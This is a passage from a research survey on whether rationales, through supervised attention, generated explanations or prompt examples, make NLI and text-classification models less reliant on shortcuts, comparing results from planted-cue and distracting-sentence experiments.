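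*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) later used label-first training with T5-large and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, again with more than 700 models. It compared ways of choosing a small number of examples with rationales against random choice and training on the full data. The comparison addresses how many rationales a model needs, and which ones, more than whether it would do better with labels alone.

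#### The tests disagree about what is robust

A model that improved on one challenge set often failed to improve on another. Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between changes on different tests across all their settings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between HANS and CAD was only 0.271, so the change on one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the change on the other. The correlation between SNLI-hard and HANS was 0.449. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set also did not reliably predict the other measures, with correlations as low as 0.496 in absolute value.

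Part of the disagreement probably comes from HANS. After training on 1,000 pairs without rationales, the four models in the tables scored between 50.2% and 52.7%, barely better than guessing. With rationales, T5-large fell from 51.5% to 50.4%. If it labelled every entailment item correctly, its accuracy on the non-entailment items fell from 3% to 1%. A model this close to chance has not learned to resist the overlap shortcut with or without rationales, so small changes on HANS are weak evidence of whether it has become more robust.

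The disagreement also makes it risky to treat "robustness" as one quantity. BART-large gained most clearly on CAD, where the edits require a model to notice a small change in meaning. Someone who tested only T5 on HANS would have concluded that writing rationales is harmful.

#### Commonsense question answering

Results were more mixed when the same models chose between answers to commonsense questions. Rationales generally helped the large versions of BART and GPT-2, but tended to hurt the others when they trained on all 7,598 questions. Most of the gains on hard questions were no larger than their standard errors. The hard questions were also not reliably harder, since BART-large scored 49.0% on them and 48.3% overall. Ross and colleagues found 43 shortcuts in this dataset, compared with 3,496 in SNLI, and suggest that rationales may have more effect where there are more shortcuts.

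Results also depended on what the rationales explained. BART-large gained 2.2 points from explanations of why the correct answer is right, but lost 4.1 from explanations of why the other answers are wrong. The loss remained after the researchers shortened those explanations, so length was not the cause. For NLI, training BART-large with explanations shuffled between examples lowered its accuracy on every test except HANS.

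### A written-rationale pipeline and supervised attention on BERT

Stacey and colleagues made the closest thing to a direct comparison between the two approaches. They rebuilt LIREx, a pipeline that highlights words, writes explanations, selects one and then predicts a label. They replaced its three RoBERTa models with BERT so that both methods could start from the same BERT baseline and train on the same data.

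| Model | Parameters | Runs | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 109 million | 25 | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.40 |
| BERT with supervised attention | 109 million | 25 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.88 |
| LIREx pipeline | 453 million | 5 | +1.02 | +0.03 | −0.85 |

All the changes are statistically significant except LIREx's 0.03-point change on SNLI-hard. LIREx removed 10% of BERT's errors on SNLI, far more than supervised attention did, but did worse on MultiNLI.

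LIREx's accuracy rose on the full SNLI test set but did not change on SNLI-hard, so the gain must come from the easy pairs, where cues in the hypothesis usually give the right answer. Since SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the test set, accuracy on the easy pairs rose from about 94.9% to 96.5%. This widened the gap between easy and hard pairs from about 15.5 to 17 points, while supervised attention narrowed it slightly.

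The pipeline fitted SNLI better and transferred worse, possibly because the classifier that selects the explanation passed on shortcuts. But the pipeline also used four models instead of one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the extra models. Stacey and colleagues did not test a pipeline of the same size without rationales, which might have given the same result.

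The original LIREx, which used RoBERTa, showed the same result to a lesser degree. Zhao and Vydiswaran report a gain of 0.32 points on SNLI, a loss of 0.27 on matched MultiNLI and a gain of 0.06 on mismatched MultiNLI, averaged over five runs. They describe its transfer as significantly better than in earlier work. That is true compared with NILE, but LIREx transferred no better than RoBERTa alone.

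The explanations may have contributed little to LIREx's labels on new data. Zhao and Vydiswaran tested the final model on matched MultiNLI with either the selected explanation or a random one of the three, and it scored 79.5% both times. With NILE's explanations, which often argue for a wrong label, choosing at random lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 72.0%. LIREx is thus less exposed to bad explanations, but its selection step seems to make little difference outside SNLI.

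### Why the two main studies do not settle which method is better

Stacey and colleagues conclude that human rationales make NLI models more robust, while Ross and colleagues warn that learning to write rationales can make models less robust. The studies differ in almost every respect besides how they use rationales, so their findings don't establish that supervising attention is a better use of rationales than generating them.

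| | Stacey and colleagues | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, and DeBERTa on SNLI | BART, T5 and GPT-2 |
| Parameters | 109 and 409 million | 140 to 774 million |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Form of rationale | Marks on input words, from highlights and free text | Free text as written |
| What the extra loss trains | Attention in the last layer | Text written after the label |
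| Settings tuned | λ, and the number and choice of heads | Learning rate |
| Runs per setting | 25 for BERT's main results | 5 |
| Threshold for an effect | p below 0.05, with and without a correction for seven tests | One standard error |
| Tests in both studies | SNLI, SNLI-hard, HANS | SNLI, SNLI-hard, HANS |
| Tests in one study only | MultiNLI, ANLI | CAD, TEST-EASY, TEST-HARD |

The amount of training data alone could explain the disagreement. Learning to write rationales removed 5.9% of BART-large's errors on SNLI-hard with 1,000 training pairs, while supervised attention removed 3.8% of BERT's with 550,152 pairs. Writing rationales looks better in that comparison, but worse when BERT is compared with BART-base at 100,000 pairs. The two studies' training sizes do not overlap, and there are no results at different training sizes to show whether supervised attention on NLI also helps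 most with little data.

A difference between supervised BERT and a T5 that writes rationales could also come entirely from the choice of model. Training on the same rationales in the same format affected BART and T5 differently. Attention supervision had no effect on e-SNLI performance with BERT but slightly reduced it with ModernBERT.

Stacey and colleagues also put more effort into making their method work than Ross and colleagues did. They searched for the best attention heads to supervise and the best strength of supervision, and supervising all 12 heads would have given a smaller gain. Ross and colleagues deliberately tested a standard way of training models to write rationales and tuned only the learning rate. A weight on the rationale loss, like the one in Camburu and colleagues' network, might have prevented some of the drops in performance with large training sets.

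Finally, the papers use different thresholds for counting a change as an effect. At the usual 0.05 threshold, BART-large's gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and CAD would still count, but its gain on TEST-HARD would not. Many of the smaller gains and losses that Ross and colleagues report would probably not count either.

A fair comparison would keep the model fixed. For example, one could train BART on the same SNLI pairs with labels only, with supervised attention and with written rationales, at several data sizes, and test all three versions on SNLI-hard, HANS and CAD. BART is suitable because it has attention to supervise and can also write text. Until someone runs such an experiment, it is safer to conclude only that supervised attention helps BERT a little when it trains on all of SNLI, and that writing rationales helps BART-large a little when it trains on 1,000 pairs. Neither result shows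 how the other method would have performed under the same conditions. The results also don't cover rationale-first training, for which Ludan and colleagues reported gains on shortcuts they had planted themselves.

### Rationales in the prompt

Larger language models can learn from rationales without fine-tuning. In-context learning uses a prompt that contains a few solved examples, and the model follows their pattern to solve a new one. If the examples include explanations, the model writes its own explanation before the label.

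He, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, with five models and eight examples per prompt. They used explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, which was given three human explanations to imitate. The table gives accuracy without explanations, with human explanations and with ChatGPT's, averaged over four sets of examples.

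| Model | HANS: none / human / ChatGPT | ANLI: none / human / ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0 / 56.0 / 58.2 | 39.8 / 43.9 / 46.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0 / 64.3 / 77.4 | 47.1 / 49.4 / 52.1 |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4 / 62.9 / 74.5 | 50.0 / 48.2 / 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7 / 65.2 / 73.3 | 54.2 / 49.0 / 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.4 / 71.0 / 76.0 | 56.1 / 59.8 / 59.6 |

Human explanations lowered accuracy on HANS for four of the five models, while ChatGPT's explanations raised it for all five. He et al. think the wording of the human explanations caused the drop. Many of them restate the premise and hypothesis in the form "if this, then that", and the models copied this form. For a premise that not everyone has had certain opportunities, Zephyr's explanation repeated the premise and then the hypothesis without adding any reasoning.

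When ChatGPT had no human examples to follow, it wrote long explanations, and including these in prompts lowered average accuracy for four of the five models. Asking ChatGPT for shorter explanations raised Mistral's average accuracy over all ten datasets from 46.4% to 56.2%, compared with 50.3% without explanations. Explanations attached to the wrong examples also lowered accuracy, so the models did not benefit merely from having more text in the prompt.

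It is less clear whether explanations reduced the models' reliance on shortcuts. Without explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy was 10.5 points higher on SNLI than its average on seven adversarial NLI sets. With ChatGPT's explanations, the gap fell to 5.6 points. Zephyr's gap went from 9.9 to 10.5 points, because it improved on SNLI at least as much as on the adversarial sets. Zephyr seems to have become better at NLI in general, while GPT-3.5-turbo improved mainly on the adversarial sets.

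#### Explanations for wrong labels as well as right ones

Each of those explanations supports the correct label. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, added explanations for the other two labels and told the model to pick the label with the most valid reasoning. This resembles NILE, except that a single language model writes all three explanations and weighs them. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the prompts. The table compares prompts with no explanations, one explanation per example, and one explanation for every label. The ANLI figure is the average of its three rounds.

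| Model | SNLI: none / one / all | HANS: none / one / all | ANLI: none / one / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.0 / 90.0 / 90.3 | 88.1 / 86.4 / 88.9 | 64.4 / 68.2 / 70.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.8 / 85.7 / 82.7 | 86.9 / 87.8 / 88.4 | 67.5 / 67.8 / 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 / 84.7 / 84.0 | 73.1 / 78.3 / 85.4 | 63.5 / 68.3 / 69.4 |
| Phi-4 14B | 85.5 / 90.0 / 80.5 | 81.0 / 84.1 / 84.5 | 63.9 / 65.4 / 67.4 |
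| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 59.6 / 63.2 / 66.1 | 74.7 / 78.5 / 81.7 | 51.6 / 54.0 / 55.1 |

Explanations for every label improved all five models on HANS and ANLI, by as much as 12 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on HANS. But four of the five lost accuracy on SNLI, where Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 7 points. NILE, in contrast, lost much more on new data than on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that following the patterns in the examples works well when the test data come from the same source, and that generating explanations draws the model away from those patterns. If some of the patterns are shortcuts, part of the loss on SNLI comes from no longer using them. Accuracy could also fall because the model drops SNLI's conventions, such as the assumption that both sentences describe the same photo, when it argues for every label.

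The changes in GPT-4o's answers suggest more than one kind of improvement. Of 42 ANLI pairs where the two kinds of explanation prompt led to different answers, GPT-4o answered 24 with "neutral" when given one explanation per example, but chose another label when given explanations for all three labels. It had often treated missing information as a reason for "neutral", even when the premise allowed an inference. For instance, it could infer when an American football player's career ended from other details in the text. Making such inferences is better reasoning, but doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o relied less on shortcuts. Arguing for every label also led it to a wrong answer when it brought in outside knowledge about a film director.

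### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning without being shown examples. This resembles rationale-first generation, but the reasoning does not have to imitate human explanations of NLI labels. Honda and Oka compared this kind of reasoning with explanations in the prompt by adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" to prompts without explanations. GPT-4o's average on ANLI rose from 64.4% to 68.8%, about the same as with one explanation per example (68.2%). Ordinary rationales in the prompt therefore had no measurable benefit over the instruction for a model that can already reason in text. Explanations for every label did slightly better, at 70.9%, but merely telling GPT-4o to consider each label did not.

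DeepSeek-R1 8B is the only model in the comparison trained specifically to reason at length. It gained 7 points on HANS from explanations for every label, so a reasoning model can still benefit from examples of how to weigh the options. It was also the least accurate of the five models on SNLI and ANLI, but it is the smallest and was compared with much larger models, so these results can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of size.

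A better test switches reasoning on and off in one model. GPT-4o's gain on ANLI comes from such a test, but ANLI measures the ability to follow long passages as well as resistance to shortcuts. The noun-deletion experiment by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis is closer to a shortcut test, but Grok 4.7 was its only reasoning model, so something other than reasoning could explain why Grok's results differed from those of systems that answer directly. The language models in that experiment were also highly accurate on complete items that lack MultiNLI's cues, which leaves rationales little room to improve accuracy on simple NLI.

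Reasoning may also cause errors by making models read sentences more literally than annotators do. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) found that reasoning models are almost perfect when everyday inference agrees with textbook logic, but match everyday judgements much less well when the two diverge. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models read "some" and "or" more literally with thinking switched on than with it off. In ordinary conversation, "Some of the students left" suggests that not all of them did, but in logic it is also true if everyone left. Given that premise, a model that takes the logical reading would label the hypothesis "Not all of the students left" as neutral, where many annotators would choose entailment. Its accuracy would fall on such pairs even if it had not relied on a shortcut.

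## Experiments with shortcuts planted by the researchers

SNLI contains thousands of natural shortcuts, and nobody has a version without them to train on for comparison. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data, then test models on data where it no longer predicts the label. In one such experiment on NLI, training GPT-3 to write a rationale before the label made it rely much less on the planted shortcut. Supervising BERT's attention on film reviews also reduced its reliance on a planted shortcut, but only slightly. Both planted shortcuts were far stronger than most natural ones and had little or nothing to do with the task.

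### How a planted cue measures reliance

The design compares two training sets, one in which a chosen cue predicts the label and one in which it does not. If a model does worse on the same test set after training on the first, the drop is an estimate of how much the cue misled it.

The test examples can contain the cue at random or always with the wrong label. To see what each version measures, suppose there are two equally common labels. A classifier follows the cue on a share *r* of the examples and otherwise does the task properly, with accuracy *a*. A random cue gives the right label half the time and a reversed cue never does, so

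$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{random}} = \tfrac{r}{2} + (1-r)\,a, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{reversed}} = (1-r)\,a$$

If *a* is 90% and *r* is 50%, the classifier scores 70% when the cue is random and 45% when it is reversed, so reversing the cue is the more sensitive test. If the cue appears in half of the test examples, *r* also equals the correlation between the cue and the predicted label, so the correlation gives a second estimate of reliance.

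A third option is to leave the cue out of the test examples. That shows whether the model has learned anything besides the cue, but not whether it would follow the cue if it were there.

### Writing the rationale before the label

Ludan and colleagues planted cues in four tasks with two labels each. For NLI they used e-SNLI and merged neutral and contradiction into one label. They planted the cues by choosing which pairs to train on, without inserting anything into the sentences. To make plural nouns a cue, for example, they selected 500 entailments whose first noun is plural, such as one with the premise "Children smiling and waving at camera", and 500 pairs with the merged label whose first noun is not plural. A model could label all 1,000 training pairs correctly from that noun alone. They drew the 500 test pairs from the original data, where the cue is almost unrelated to the label.

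The other three cues were above-average length, a first verb in the present tense, and membership in one of two clusters of similar sentences. A person could hardly spot the last of these. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 either on labels alone or on the human explanation followed by the label. The table gives accuracy on the e-SNLI test pairs and the correlation between the cue and the model's predictions.

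| Planted cue | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, rationale first | Correlation, labels only | Correlation, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 89.2 | | |
| Length | 69.8 | 76.2 | 0.467 | 0.291 |
| Present tense | 76.0 | 86.6 | 0.336 | 0.055 |
| Sentence cluster | 70.6 | 89.2 | 0.595 | 0.147 |
| Plural noun | 69.0 | 85.4 | 0.578 | 0.221 |
| Average of the four cues | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.494 | 0.179 |

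A planted cue lowered the label-only model's accuracy by 20.3 points on average and the rationale-first model's by 4.9. The two measures of reliance agree fairly well. By the formula above, the label-only model's accuracies imply that it followed the cue on about 49% of the pairs, which matches the correlation of 0.494. For the rationale-first model, the accuracies imply about 12% and the correlation about 18%. Without a planted cue, however, writing rationales lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

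A fifth cue, specific to e-SNLI, was the presence of words such as "woman" or "girl" in the premise. The label-only model fell to 55.8%, close to guessing, while the rationale-first model scored 86.6%. The correlation with the cue was 0.684 for the label-only model and 0.080 for the rationale-first model.

These scores are imprecise. Ludan and colleagues report no standard errors, and their paper gives different scores for what appears to be the same setup. The label-only model scores 76.0% in one place and 85.8% in another with the present-tense cue, and 70.6% and 61.4% with the sentence clusters. A single score could therefore be off by ten points. But the rationale-first model did better with every cue, including in the repeated setups, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance.

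Rationales helped less on some of the other tasks. They reduced the average drop from 15.1 to 6.0 points when GPT-3 judged whether claims are true, and from 11.2 to 4.7 when it judged whether social media posts are offensive. The drop was already small when it chose the more sensible of two sentences, and rationales reduced it only from 5.1 to 3.9. Across all tasks, rationales were useful mainly when the label-only model had picked up the cue strongly. That model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.470 when rationales raised accuracy and 0.128 when they lowered it.

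### Smaller models

The same experiment with smaller models shows why the drop in accuracy can mislead. The table below gives e-SNLI results averaged over the same four cues, with the label-only model first and the rationale-first model second in each cell.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no planted cue | Accuracy, planted cue | Correlation with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 0.1 billion | 85.6 / 46.2 | 55.0 / 44.1 | 0.791 / 0.411 |
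| T5-base | 0.2 billion | 86.6 / 55.6 | 68.2 / 45.2 | 0.505 / 0.248 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 86.8 / 72.7 | 63.9 / 59.6 | 0.568 / 0.363 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 88.0 / 76.4 | 59.1 / 62.7 | 0.754 / 0.599 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 90.4 / 86.0 | 65.1 / 67.4 | 0.639 / 0.496 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 91.4 / 88.2 | 70.0 / 80.7 | 0.546 / 0.228 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 91.6 / 89.2 | 71.4 / 84.4 | 0.494 / 0.179 |

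With rationales, BART-base scored 46.2% before a cue was planted, which is worse than guessing between two labels. Planting a cue lowered its accuracy by only 2.1 points, compared with 30.6 without rationales, but this is weak evidence of robustness. A model that has not learned the task has almost no accuracy to lose, and its predictions are unlikely to correlate with anything. The same applies to T5-base.

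Accuracy with the cue planted is a better measure. Rationales improved it for all four GPT-3 models and lowered it for three other, smaller models. Ludan and colleagues suspect that small models cannot write good enough explanations, which would be especially harmful in a model that writes its rationale before its answer. However, over all four tasks, Curie got 95% of the accuracy improvement of Davinci, the largest model, with less than a tenth of the parameters.

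### Weaker cues and more training data

A cue that is right in every training example is an extreme case, so Ludan and colleagues weakened the sentence-cluster cue by adding pairs that contradict it. They describe the cue's strength as its correlation with the label. If half of the pairs have the cue, a correlation of 0.8 means that the cue agrees with the label in 90% of pairs. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 on e-SNLI, again with the label-only model first.

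| Correlation in training | Pairs that fit the cue | 1,000 training pairs | 4,000 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 91.4 / 86.8 | 94.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 85.8 / 82.8 | 90.8 / 90.6 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 84.2 / 87.0 | 88.4 / 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 81.0 / 86.8 | 83.2 / 91.0 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61.4 / 79.8 | 58.8 / 87.6 |

Rationales helped only when the correlation was about 0.8 or higher. Below that, the label-only model was more accurate. With 1,000 pairs, the label-only model's accuracy fell by about 20 points when the correlation rose from 0.9 to 1.0, although only 50 of the pairs changed from contradicting the cue to fitting it. Those 50 exceptions apparently helped the label-only model as much as rationales did when there were no exceptions.

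With a perfect cue, the advantage of rationales grew from 18.4 to 28.8 points when the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 pairs. The label-only model got slightly worse, presumably because the added pairs reinforced the cue and none contradicted it. The models trained on 4,000 pairs also used a higher learning rate and went through their data once instead of four times, so the amount of data may not be the only cause of these changes.

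### Model-written rationales and examples in the prompt

Explanations written by a model also helped. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten human explanations as examples and had it explain more training pairs, giving it the correct label for each. They added each new explanation to the pool from which they drew later examples. Fine-tuning on these explanations raised accuracy on e-SNLI by 10.1 points over fine-tuning on labels alone, compared with 13.1 points for human explanations. On fact-checking, the gains were 8.3 points with model-written explanations and 10.0 with human ones, and the model-written explanations reduced the correlation with the cue slightly more.

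They also tried to repair a label-only model after it had learned the cue, by adding ten examples to the prompt in which the cue did not predict the label. This raised average accuracy on e-SNLI from 71.4% to 79.8%, but only to 74.4% when the examples included explanations. Examples without explanations worked well for length, tense and plural nouns but barely helped with the sentence clusters.

### Planted punctuation and supervised attention

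The corresponding test of attention supervision used sentiment classification rather than NLI. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced every full stop and question mark in positive reviews with an exclamation mark, and every full stop and exclamation mark in negative reviews with a question mark. They then tested the models on reviews with the same cue, with the cue reversed and with ordinary punctuation.

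The researchers compared human rationales with randomly chosen words as targets for the model's attention. The random words came from outside the human rationale where possible and never included the planted punctuation, so training on either target steers attention away from it. The table gives average F1 over three seeds, with the squared-error loss for BERT and the absolute-error loss for DeBERTa. The researchers singled out these losses because they had done well on unaltered film reviews.

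| Reviews with the cue | Supervision | BERT, reversed | BERT, ordinary | DeBERTa, reversed | DeBERTa, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 0.07 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 25% | Random words | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| 25% | Human rationales | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 50% | None | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| 50% | Human rationales | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
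| 75% | None | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 75% | Random words | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 75% | Human rationales | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

All these models scored at least 0.95 when the punctuation cue pointed to the right label. Unsupervised BERT, trained with the cue in a quarter of its reviews, also scored 0.89 on ordinary reviews, so it had learned to judge sentiment. But it scored only 0.07 when the cue was reversed. It followed the cue whenever the cue was informative in training, and a test on ordinary reviews would not have revealed this.

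Supervision with human rationales reduced BERT's reliance on the punctuation only a little. If F1 is treated as accuracy, the formula for reversed cues implies that BERT followed the punctuation on about 92% of the reviews without rationale supervision and 70% with it. When half the training reviews had the cue, the figures were 100% and 92%. The best of these BERT scores, 0.27, is well below the 0.5 that guessing would give.

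Supervision helped BERT most on ordinary reviews when 75% of the training data contained the cue, raising F1 from 0.55 to 0.83. Only 125 of the 500 training reviews lacked the cue. The supervision seems to have helped BERT more by getting it to learn about sentiment as well as the punctuation than by getting it to ignore the punctuation.

DeBERTa relied less on the cue from the start, and its gains on reversed reviews look larger but are much less certain. When a quarter of the reviews had the cue, the standard deviation across the three seeds was about 0.25 both with and without human rationales, which is larger than the gain from 0.51 to 0.73.

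BERT usually scored higher when its attention was trained on human rationales than on random words. Across five losses and three amounts of planted punctuation, human rationales gave a higher score on reversed reviews in 8 of 15 comparisons, the same score in 6 and a lower one in 1. On ordinary reviews, they gave a higher score in 11, the same in 1 and a lower one in 3. Herrewijnen and colleagues also found that giving the attention loss more weight (a larger λ) improved scores on reversed reviews when the target was human rationales. The choice of words therefore mattered here, although random words often worked as well on unaltered data. The evidence for DeBERTa is weaker. Under squared error, its published scores for human and random words are identical in every condition, which may be a reporting error.

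### Distracting text added only at test time

Chen and colleagues did not change the training data, but inserted a misleading sentence into each test example. This measures whether a model can ignore irrelevant text, not whether it resists a shortcut that was available during training. They tested rationalise-then-predict models, which classify an example using only the parts they select.

None of their five tasks is NLI, but one of them, fact verification, is similar. The model receives a claim and a passage and decides whether the passage supports the claim. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", the researchers added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to the passage. This sentence resembles the claim but has no bearing on it. Adding random words or unrelated sentences from Wikipedia lowered the models' scores by only one or two points, so the table covers the misleading sentences. It gives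 scores before and after the insertion for BERT and one of the two rationalise-then-predict designs.

| Task | BERT given the whole text | Rationalise-then-predict | The same, trained on human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact verification | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Reading questions answered from the text | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
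| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | |

Selecting part of the text reduced the drop on four of the five tasks. Training the selection on human rationales made the drop larger again, by 3.6, 3.2 and 9.4 points on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. They summarise this as 4 to 10 points and conclude that supervision with human rationales does not guarantee robustness.

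However, training with human rationales hardly changed the scores after the insertion (−1.2, +0.1 and 0.0 points), while it raised the scores on unaltered text by 2.4 to 9.4 points. The larger drop therefore mostly reflects the higher starting point. Human rationales made these models better at the task but did not help them withstand misleading text.

The supervised models were easily misled because the inserted sentences look like evidence. On the fact verification task, with the sentence placed at the start of the passage, the supervised model selected it in 88% of the examples and the unsupervised one in 56%. The supervised model was 92.4% accurate when it selected the real evidence and left out the inserted sentence, but 74.1% accurate when it selected the inserted sentence and left out the real evidence.

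The hotel reviews show the same weakness without any human rationales. The task was to judge cleanliness, and the inserted sentence said that "my car" was dirty or clean. The model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. In the beer reviews, where the task was to judge appearance, it selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. The position of the inserted sentence also mattered. On the questions answered from the text, a misleading sentence at the end lowered the score from 77.1 to 72.1, and one at the beginning lowered it to 40.9.

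#### Training models to ignore the inserted text

Chen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the model for selecting them. On fact verification, the supervised model's accuracy on misleading text rose from 81.4% to 86.1%, and the share of examples in which it selected the misleading sentence fell from 88% to 30%. The model improved even though the Wikipedia sentences, unlike the misleading ones, were unrelated to the passages.

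Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, went further and trained on the same kind of misleading sentence that they used in the test. They compared three approaches: adding these sentences to an ordinary classifier's training data, training a selecting model to drop them, and training a selecting model on human rationales, which also leave them out. The table gives accuracy on test examples with a misleading sentence.

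| Training | BERT, fact verification | BERT, reading questions | RoBERTa, fact verification | RoBERTa, reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 78.9 | 62.6 | 83.0 | 76.5 |
| Ordinary classifier, misleading sentences added | 84.8 | 61.6 | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Selecting model, human rationales only | 76.7 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 74.9 |
| Selecting model, trained to drop misleading sentences | 87.7 | 66.2 | 93.4 | 85.1 |
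| Selecting model, misleading sentences added, human rationales | 87.5 | 69.4 | 93.4 | 82.5 |

Human rationales alone helped in two cases and hurt in two. Models trained this way kept 60% to 92% of the misleading words but only 8% to 18% of the other words, so misleading words made up a larger share of the selected text than of the original. Models trained to drop the misleading sentences kept at most 6% of those words and more than 95% of the rest. When the training data included the misleading sentences, human rationales made a clear difference only for the reading questions, where they helped BERT and hurt RoBERTa.

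Zhang and colleagues note that their method assumes a known type of attack and that they tested only one. The method carried over from automatically generated sentences to ones people had rewritten, where BERT's score on a third set of questions rose from 62.8 to 83.1. It would be hard to apply to natural NLI shortcuts such as "sleeping", because they are often part of the evidence.

Irrelevant text also misleads newer models that write out their reasoning. *SWEET* (2026) reduces this problem on mathematics questions by finding and editing the weights through which irrelevant information affects the reasoning. The method needs no further training or human rationales. Across five open-weight reasoning models, it raised average accuracy both with and without the irrelevant information.

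### Why rationales helped more with planted cues than with natural ones

Ludan and colleagues found large gains from writing rationales, while Ross and colleagues found small gains with little data and frequent losses with more. Their experiments differ in the order of the output, the size of the models, the amount of data and the strength of the shortcuts.

Order could matter because a rationale-first model has to base its label on an explanation, and knowing that a noun is plural helps little in writing one. The label-first models of Ross and colleagues don't have to do this, and training on the label-only copies in their data reinforced predicting the label directly from the sentence pair, whether or not they used a shortcut.

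But the rationale-first order did worse without a planted cue. Both groups trained BART-base on 1,000 e-SNLI pairs, and rationales lowered its accuracy by 39 points in the rationale-first experiment and raised it by 0.2 points in the label-first one. The training differed in other ways too, since the rationale-first model had four passes through the data and the label-first model had up to 50. Neither group tried both orders, so the effect of order on a model's reliance on a planted cue is unknown.

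Model size seems to explain the disagreement better. Ross and colleagues' largest model has 774 million parameters, while in the other group's planted-cue experiment on e-SNLI, rationales raised accuracy only for models with at least 2.7 billion. Both groups generally found that the larger models in a family benefited more.

More training pairs made rationales more useful when the planted cue was perfect, but less useful with natural shortcuts. This may be because extra SNLI pairs include more exceptions to each natural shortcut, so a model trained only on labels can learn from them when a cue is wrong. A perfect planted cue has no exceptions, however many pairs are added.

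Cue strength may be the most important difference. The z-statistics that Ross and colleagues used can be converted into the correlations used for planted cues. If *n* of *N* training pairs contain a feature, its correlation with the label is

$$\phi = \frac{z}{\sqrt{N-n}}$$

SNLI has about 549,000 training pairs, so the z of 81 for "sleeping" corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.11 with contradiction, and the z of 140 for high word overlap corresponds to about 0.2 with entailment. Many word cues together are stronger. The predictions of the hypothesis-only classifier that labelled 67% of SNLI correctly have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the labels, assuming that it chose each label about equally often. All of these correlations are below 0.8, the level at which rationales began to help GPT-3. At 0.2 and 0.6, rationales lowered its accuracy.

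This comparison is limited because a correlation over the whole dataset understates the effect of a rare word. "Sleeping", for example, can almost determine the label in the few pairs that contain it. The threshold of 0.8 also comes from only one cue, one task and one model. Still, the results with weaker planted cues look much more like those with natural shortcuts than the headline results do.

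### What planted cues cannot show about natural ones

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. Some are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, which could be replaced without changing the sentiment. Others, such as a negation word in NLI, are necessary for determining the label but not sufficient. Balancing the training data, or removing the feature from the model's internal representation, works for irrelevant features. For necessary features, balancing does not make a model equally accurate with and without the feature, and removing the feature significantly lowers accuracy.

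Most planted cues are irrelevant in this sense. People have no reason to mention the tense of a verb or the punctuation of a review in their rationales, so training on those rationales directs the model away from the cue. It can direct the model towards natural NLI shortcuts, however, because people who explain a contradiction often cite "sleeping" or "no". Planted punctuation was therefore a favourable case for attention supervision, but BERT still followed the punctuation most of the time.

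Of the planted cues, the one based on words such as "woman" is the most like a natural cue. Explanations in e-SNLI can repeat these words, and the words sometimes affect the label, as when the premise describes a woman and the hypothesis changes her to a man. Rationales reduced GPT-3's reliance on this cue more than on any of the others. This is encouraging, but it is a single result, and the cue matched the label in every training pair.

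Researchers who plant a cue also don't have to decide whether it counts as a shortcut, because they made it spurious themselves. With a natural cue such as "not", someone has to judge whether a model that uses it is taking a shortcut or reading the sentence. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) uses negation in NLI as an example when it argues that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

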